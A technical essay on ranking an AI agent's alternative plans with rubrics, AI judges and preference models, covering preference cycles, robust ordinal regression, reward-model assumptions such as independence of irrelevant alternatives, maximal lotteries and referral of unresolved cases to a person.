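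The drawback of judging plans side by side is that the verdicts may not form a ranking. Suppose an agent drafts a fast plan, a reversible plan and a cheap plan, which score (9, 6, 3), (3, 9, 6) and (6, 3, 9) on speed, ease of reversal and low cost. Under equal weights, all three tie. Now suppose the rubric for each pair gives a weight of 0.6 to the criterion where the two plans differ most and 0.2 to each of the others. The fast plan then beats the reversible plan, the reversible plan beats the cheap plan, and the cheap plan beats the fast plan.

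| Comparison | Speed | Ease of reversal | Low cost | Weighted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast plan over reversible plan | +6 | −3 | −3 | 2.4 |
| Reversible plan over cheap plan | −3 | +6 | −3 | 2.4 |
| Cheap plan over fast plan | −3 | −3 | +6 | 2.4 |

Each of the three plans beats one rival and loses to the other, so the preferences form a cycle. Ordinary comparisons can also produce cycles. Tripathi and colleagues found them in 7.6% of samples for Llama 3 70B and 10.8% for the 8B model. Writing a new rubric for each pair gives the judge a plausible reason for every step of the cycle, which may make the inconsistency harder to notice.

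The judge might also write criteria to fit a first impression. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, the model that set the weights saw none of the candidate answers, so their style couldn't influence the priorities. But a judge writing a rubric for one pair of plans has seen both, and if the more confident plan is impressive, the judge could add a criterion such as "shows clear command of the migration." One safeguard would be to have the judge choose criteria from a list that the engineer approved before the agent drafted its plans.

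Comparing every pair also takes more work than scoring each plan once. Eight plans form 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge reads each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the plan listed first. Scoring them separately takes eight judgments, or 80 if the judge checks ten criteria one at a time. A knockout needs only seven comparisons to find a winner, but it can't reveal a cycle. With the three plans in the table, the winner would be whichever plan was left out of the first comparison.

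## Eliciting and combining preferences without fixed weights

A developer can rank plans without choosing a single set of weights. The engineer chooses between a few pairs of whole plans, and the developer keeps every weighting that fits those choices. One plan then ranks above another only if it scores higher under all the remaining weightings. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) developed this method, called robust ordinal regression, in *Ordinal regression revisited*, partly because people find it easier to compare options than to state numbers.

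### What one choice reveals

Plan A scores 8 on speed and 4 on ease of reversal, while plan B scores 4 and 8. If speed has weight *w* and ease of reversal has weight 1 − *w*, A leads B by 8*w* − 4 points, so an engineer who picks A must give speed a weight above 1/2. This choice narrows the admissible weight set, which contains every weighting consistent with the engineer's choices, from values of *w* between 0 and 1 to values between 1/2 and 1.

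That choice also settles some comparisons the engineer never made. A plan scoring (9, 3) leads one scoring (6, 5) by 5*w* − 2, which is at least 0.5 for every admissible weight, so (9, 3) is better. Its lead over a plan scoring (7, 7) is 6*w* − 4, which ranges from −1 to 2, so the method can't rank these two. The developer can ask the engineer to choose between them next, which would show whether *w* is above or below 2/3.

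In general, plan *x* ranks above plan *y* if its smallest possible lead over the admissible set *W* is positive:

$$\min_{w \in W}\ \sum_{k} w_k\,\bigl(v_k(x) - v_k(y)\bigr) > 0$$

Linear programming finds this minimum quickly even for a long rubric. Greco and colleagues call a plan necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under every value function that fits the person's choices, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under one or more. Before the person has chosen anything, necessary preference is the same as dominance. Each informative choice then settles more pairs.

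Their own version is more cautious than this example because it allows any additive value function whose terms never fall as a score rises, not just those with constant weights. Choosing A over B then shows only that going from 4 to 8 on speed is worth more than going from 4 to 8 on ease of reversal. It no longer follows that the engineer would prefer (9, 3) to (6, 5), since they might care very little about speed above 6.

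A plan scoring (9, 4) is still better than one scoring (3, 7), and anyone can check the reasoning. The (9, 4) plan is faster than A and just as easy to reverse, the engineer chose A over B, and B beats (3, 7) on both criteria. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) proposes step-by-step explanations for conclusions like this.

Sometimes no weighting fits all of a person's choices. If the engineer picks A over B but also prefers (3, 9) to (7, 5), *w* must be both above and below 1/2, so the admissible set is empty. Greco and colleagues suggest allowing the value functions to curve more, asking the person to reconsider a choice, or accepting a function that comes close to fitting the choices. Allowing more curvature is enough here, because the engineer may care a great deal about getting from 8 to 9 on ease of reversal.

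This method doesn't work for the engineer who preferred B when both plans included a check for corrupted records and A when neither did, because no additive function fits those choices. But a single careless answer can also leave no additive function that fits, so the developer should repeat the conflicting questions before ruling out an additive function.

### Judges that fill in the missing weights

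*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to examine AI judges. If a rubric lists criteria but gives no rule for trading them off, many weightings are admissible, and for some pairs of answers, neither answer wins under all of those weightings. A judge may still pick a winner without stating the trade-off behind its choice, and the paper calls this silent value completion.

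In the first test, the judge was told only which answer did better on each of five pass/fail criteria, or that the two were equal, so it did not have to read the answers. It was instructed to name a winner only if one answer dominated the other, without adding weights or counting which answer won more criteria. Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, correctly judged all 2,855 pairs in which one answer dominated or the two had equal results. On the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they wrongly named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

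Pan and colleagues then swapped the two answers' positions. The models chose the same winner as before in 577 cases, and in all of them the winner had met more criteria. With reasoning enabled, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments.

Reasoning didn't remove the problem when the instructions left the trade-off open. Given the actual answers in conflicting pairs, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations, and in 119 of those it gave no reason linking the criteria to its verdict. It picked a winner 5% of the time when each answer was ahead on one criterion, but 96% of the time when one answer led by four criteria to one. When Pan and colleagues told it to withhold a verdict on conflicting pairs, it did so all 400 times.

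A developer who leaves out the weights will therefore often get a verdict close to a count of the criteria met. The developer may have wanted that, but nobody reading the verdict can tell whether the near-equal weighting came from the rubric or the judge.

### How much dominance settles

Pan and colleagues also applied the method to scores from people instead of an AI judge. They used HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare AI systems on four criteria (task performance, communication style, flow of the interaction, and trust and safety) and name an overall winner. The table covers 30,425 comparisons and shows what three increasingly strong assumptions about the weights add. The percentages exclude comparisons that people called an overall tie, and the last percentage follows from the paper's error counts.

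| Comparisons settled | Assumption needed | Number | Disagreement with the overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side dominates | Every weight is positive | 23,732 | 0.9% |
| Three criteria against one | Every weight is between 0.2 and 0.4 | 756 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tied | All weights are equal | 2,222 | 13.1% |

Dominance settled 78% of the comparisons. When each weight is between 0.2 and 0.4, any three of the four criteria have a combined weight of at least 0.6, so they outweigh the fourth. Two criteria might have a combined weight of only 0.4, which a single opposing criterion could match, so those comparisons can't be settled without further assumptions.

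These results are fairly favorable to fixed weights. Even in the last row, equal weights matched people's overall preference about 87% of the time. But people who like one answer may rate it higher on every criterion, which would create dominance where more careful raters would find a conflict.

An admissible set of weights can also give one criterion priority without fixing its exact weight. In another version, Pan and colleagues capped the weight on trust and safety at 0.55 and each of the other weights at 0.40. The method then gave no verdict in the 238 cases where trust and safety alone conflicted with the other three criteria, but it decided the other 518 three-to-one conflicts. This version made 14 fewer errors than the symmetric one, and its coverage of comparisons was 0.8 percentage points lower.

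### Four questions per rater

Pan and colleagues inferred a separate set of weights for each of 80 raters in MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judge each pair of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They used up to four of each rater's earliest conflicting comparisons, then tested the weights on 4,847 later ones. At least one set of weights fitted for 78 of the 80 raters.

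This is only weak support for additive preferences, because the test was too easy to pass. Each rater supplied at most four choices, and many had fewer conflicts on record, so the 80 raters supplied only 180 choices in total. Fourteen raters supplied nothing that favored either answer, so their sets could not have been empty. With three criteria, additive preferences may allow all four possible patterns of answers to two choices, and 11 of the 16 patterns for four choices. Raising the maximum from one choice to two, four and eight increased the number of empty sets from zero to one, two and four, but even at eight, raters averaged fewer than three choices each.

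Predicting new choices is a harder test. The inferred weights settled 110 comparisons that dominance had left open, and the rater had an overall preference in 106 of them. The weights predicted 16 of those wrong (15.1%), while dominance had an error rate of 0.7%. Allowing up to eight choices didn't lower the error rate, with 16 errors in 95. The raters may have changed their priorities from one request to the next or been inconsistent about close cases. The scores were also coarse, with only five possible values for each criterion. There were too few choices per rater to tell these explanations apart.

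Another MultiPref experiment suggests that whose scores are used is a bigger problem than how the criteria are weighted. Pan and colleagues replaced each rater's scores on the three criteria with the average scores of the other three raters, keeping the pair of answers, the overall verdict and the dominance rule the same. On the 2,707 comparisons that the rule could decide with both sets of scores, errors rose from 16 (0.6%) to 780 (28.8%). Using one other rater's scores instead of an average had about the same effect. A rater's own scores gave fewer errors for 73 of the 80 raters and the same number for the other seven.

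Dominance doesn't depend on the exact weights, so different weights can't explain this increase. The raters disagreed about which answer was more helpful or truthful. The 0.6% is probably too low, because the same general impression may have influenced a rater's scores and overall verdict. But a reranker that uses an AI judge has to predict a person's preference from scores that person didn't give, as in the comparison with other raters. When GPT-6.1-sol supplied the scores for 120 pairs, each shown in both orders, dominance contradicted the human rater in 56 of 153 settled cases. A developer could refine an engineer's weights for weeks and gain little if the judge and the engineer disagree about which plan is easier to reverse.

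### Models that score a plan against its rivals

Robust ordinal regression still scores each plan separately, so a third plan can't change the order of A and B. The context-dependent model from Seshadri and colleagues drops this restriction by letting every other option raise or lower a plan's appeal. A compact version of the model gives option *x* in a set *C* the value

$$U(x \mid C) = \Bigl(\sum_{z \in C \setminus x} c_z\Bigr) \cdot t_x$$

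and makes the probability of choosing *x* proportional to the exponential of that value. Here $t_x$ is a list of numbers that describes option *x*, and $c_z$ is a list that describes the influence of option *z*. The sum in brackets works like a set of weights that the other options determine. Tversky and Simonson had proposed weights of this kind, but an analyst had to choose them by hand, whereas this model learns them from choices.

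For the database move, each plan could be described by its rubric scores alone. Suppose speed has a weight of 0.6 and ease of reversal 0.4 when the agent offers only A and B, and adding an inferior near-copy of B shifts 0.15 of the weight from speed to ease of reversal. A's total then falls from 6.4 to 5.8 and B's rises from 5.6 to 6.2, so B wins.

The model also provides a test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). An analyst fits the choices with and without the influence of other options and checks whether including it improves the fit by more than chance would. In simulations where IIA held, the test wrongly rejected it slightly less than the intended 5% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues applied the test to surveys of how people around San Francisco travel to work and to a shopping center, and it strongly rejected IIA. Because many people answered those surveys, a mixture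 of fixed tastes could also explain the violation. But the context-dependent model predicted new choices better than the mixtures of fixed tastes they tried.

Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, trained neural networks on the options' features, so that a network can also score plans it has never seen. In one design, a plan's score depends on a separate term for each of the *n* − 1 other plans:

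$$U(x, C) = U_0(x) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y \in C \setminus x} U_1(x, y)$$

The network learns $U_0$, the plan's value on its own, and $U_1$, the effect of having plan *y* on the same list. In the other design, the network averages the descriptions of all the plans into one summary and scores each plan against it, which takes less computation for long lists.

These networks did far better than models that score each option separately when the task required comparing options. When they had to pick out the options that no other option dominated, the two designs scored 0.94 and 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while the best separate-scoring model scored 0.61. The advantage was much smaller on real data. For hotel searches on Expedia, the better design scored 0.20 and the best separate-scoring model 0.16. On two collections of web search results, the scores were 0.46 against 0.44 and 0.55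 against 0.52. Pfannschmidt and colleagues conclude that these datasets contain only limited context dependence.

Training either kind of model requires records of complete lists, including the options people rejected, so logs of only the winning plan are not enough. Training the context-dependent model also requires lists of different lengths.

Set-dependent models are also harder to audit. With a rubric, an engineer can recompute plan A's 6.4 points from two scores and two weights, but with a set-dependent model, the engineer needs every plan that was on the list. Plan A may have lost because the agent also drafted a poor version of B. The engineer can see which plan moved the score if the model has one term per rival, but if it averages the descriptions, finding out takes further experiments, such as removing the plans one at a time.

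A reranker has to put plans in order as well as pick the best one, but a context-dependent model that only compares pairs can represent a cycle in which plan A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) prevents such cycles by building transitivity into a context-dependent model.

### Averaging several people

A company may want a ranking that reflects the preferences of several engineers. The obvious method, averaging their weights, can go wrong in several ways.

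Suppose three engineers put weights of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 on speed. The first two prefer plan A by 0.4 points, and the third prefers B by 3.2. The average weight is 0.40, so B scores 0.8 points higher under the averaged rubric, even though two of the three engineers prefer A. That might be right if the third engineer has much more at stake, but the weights can't measure whose preferences are stronger, because each engineer's weights add up to 1 and describe only that engineer's trade-offs between criteria.

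Averaging people's weights may also produce a ranking that nobody holds. Suppose two engineers score plans on speed and one other criterion. The first puts a weight of 0.9 on speed and prefers a plan scoring (10, 1), while the second puts 0.1 on speed and prefers (1, 10). The averaged rubric prefers (6, 6), which both engineers rank second. Many people would call this a fair compromise, but it doesn't describe what either engineer wants.

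The worst case occurs when people disagree about both the scores and the weights. Suppose two engineers compare the same two plans and both prefer the first.

| | Weight on speed | First plan's lead on speed | First plan's lead on ease of reversal | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 0.9 | +2 | −4 | +1.4 |
| The other engineer | 0.1 | −4 | +2 | +1.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |

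The averaged rubric rejects the plan that both engineers want. This can't happen if they agree on the scores, because the averaged rubric's total is then the average of their totals. The MultiPref results suggest that people often disagree on the scores. A safer method is to calculate each engineer's total from that engineer's own scores and weights before combining the totals.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, model each rater as a person with their own weights on the features of a text. They separate predicting preferences about new outputs from combining the preferences of people who disagree, and say that research on training language models has concentrated almost entirely on prediction. Voting theory doesn't directly solve the second problem, because voters usually rank a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas each rater sees only a few of the unlimited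 possible outputs, and the result has to apply to outputs that nobody has rated. The same difficulty arises with an agent's plans.

Adapting a voting rule can also change its meaning. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote, and many theorists think such an option should win. Dai and Fleisig's adapted condition averages the voters' leads instead of counting their votes, so it favors B for the three engineers above, even though most of them prefer A.

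### Near-copies in the data

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between answers, a reward model learns scores that explain their choices, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring answers. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry model foundational and notes that its assumptions fail in practice.

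*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) shows how near-copies can distort this kind of training when people choose from more than two answers. For the database move, suppose 60% of engineers prefer plan A and 40% prefer B, and the agent offers A, a reworded copy of A, and B. The supporters of A split evenly between the two versions, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A reward model that assumes IIA treats the 40-to-30 ratio as a preference for B and gives B the higher score, although most engineers prefer A.

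Xu and colleagues reproduced the mistake with a real reward model. They collected answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" and had GPT-4 simulate annotators who picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each training example contained one answer from each model, the reward model predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. When each example contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50% because the reward model scored the less popular GPT-3.5 answers higher.

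They say the flaw isn't pronounced in the usual method, which trains a reward model on pairs. The risk grows with longer lists, which *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) includes in its framework for training on choices and rankings. A developer fitting weights to engineers' logged choices among eight drafts should therefore group the near-copies first.

Pairwise comparisons have their own problem when the people making them disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier proof that standard RLHF in effect ranks options by how many comparisons they win, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The paper illustrates the result with colors, but it applies equally well to plans. Suppose the agent offers plan A, plan B and a version of A without its log of changes.

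- Two engineers rank them A, A without the log, B.
- Three engineers rank them B, A, A without the log.

Across all pairs and all engineers, A gets 7 wins, B gets 6 and the inferior copy gets 2. A comes first, even though three of the five engineers rank B first. If the agent hadn't written the copy, B would have won by 3 to 2. The copy didn't change anyone's preference between A and B, but it gave A an extra win from every engineer.

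In the log of choices from a list, a copy of A took votes away from A, but here an inferior copy of A adds to A's wins. A developer therefore has to know how the data were collected before correcting for copies.

### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a maximal lottery, which assigns each option a probability. Let $M_{ij}$ be the number of people who prefer option *i* to option *j*, minus the number who prefer *j* to *i*. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities *π* such that, for every other set of probabilities *π′*,

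$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \pi_i\, M_{ij}\, \pi'_j \ \ge\ 0$$

If we draw one option from the maximal lottery and another from any rival lottery, on average at least as many people prefer the first option as prefer the second. When a Condorcet winner exists, it gets all the probability. In the example above, B beats both versions of A by 3 to 2, so B is certain to win whether or not the agent writes the copy. If three plans form a cycle and each beats one other by the same margin, each gets a probability of one third.

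Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of the language model Gemma 2 2B on 2,048 simulated choices between colors. With the preferences above, the RLHF model almost always named the color in A's position, while the model trained to approximate a maximal lottery almost always named the majority's favorite. When the preferences formed a cycle, the RLHF model converged on one arbitrary color, while the maximal lottery model named each color about a third of the time. The simulations used a single question with three possible answers, so they confirm the theory but don't show how well the method works on real disagreements.

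A maximal lottery also has drawbacks. It doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so a narrow majority with little at stake can overrule a minority with a lot to lose. Few companies would want a random draw to decide how to move their database. The method also combines existing preferences but doesn't determine how those preferences depend on context, a question Maura-Rivero and colleagues leave to future work.

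### A sequence of tests

A developer can first check the scores for errors, because these can look like changing weights. The developer can then test for one kind of context dependence at a time and add only what the results show is needed.

1. Have the engineer score some plans on each criterion, compare the results with the AI judge's scores, and ask some of the same choices twice. If the scores differ, reword the criteria or correct the judge before adjusting any weights. The repeated choices show how many reversals to expect from noise in the later tests. If a language model makes the choices, the order of the options matters too. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) includes a term for order when it estimates weights from a model's choices.

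2. Look for one weighting that fits the engineer's choices across all tasks, allowing the scales to curve, and use it to predict choices set aside for the purpose. If it predicts them about as well as the engineer's own repeated answers do, a fixed rubric is good enough and the developer can stop.

3. If no weighting fits all the tasks, fit each task separately, with enough choices per task that a contradiction could show up. If every task then has an admissible weighting, the remedy is task-specific weights.

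4. If the choices within one task still conflict, test for preferential independence by changing a feature that two plans share. If the engineer's choice flips, add an interaction term for that feature, or a gate if other criteria are worthless without it.

5. Offer A and B alone, then with a near-copy of B, then with an extreme plan. If the preference between A and B changes because the third plan revealed a fact, add the fact to the task description. If it changes for no such reason, use a set-dependent model only to predict what people will pick from a list.

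6. Refer what remains to a person. This includes pairs that the admissible weights leave open, choices that no model fits, and cycles among several people's preferences.

The fifth test is the hardest to run on people. An engineer who has just chosen between A and B will remember the answer, so the developer needs separate groups. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in A's share from 60% to 45% would require about 170 people in each group. Most companies don't have that many engineers, and without such evidence they have little reason to build a set-dependent model.

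Testing an AI judge is much cheaper. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a commercial model called Jev by adding options to a question, running the versions in shuffled order, and repeating the original question at the end to check for drift. Every added option changed the odds between the correct answer and its rival by more than noise could explain. Unrelated questions in the same request had no such effect.

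Referral needn't take much time. In HUMAINE, the two-against-one conflicts made up 8.3% of the verdicts that equal weights produced but contained 54% of the errors. A person who reviewed only those conflicts would therefore see more than half of the errors, though Pan and colleagues didn't measure how many a reviewer would correct. For the database move, the referral could be a single question, such as whether the engineer would accept a drop in speed from 9 to 7 to raise ease of reversal from 3 to 7. The answer would decide between those two plans and narrow the admissible weights for later choices on the same task.
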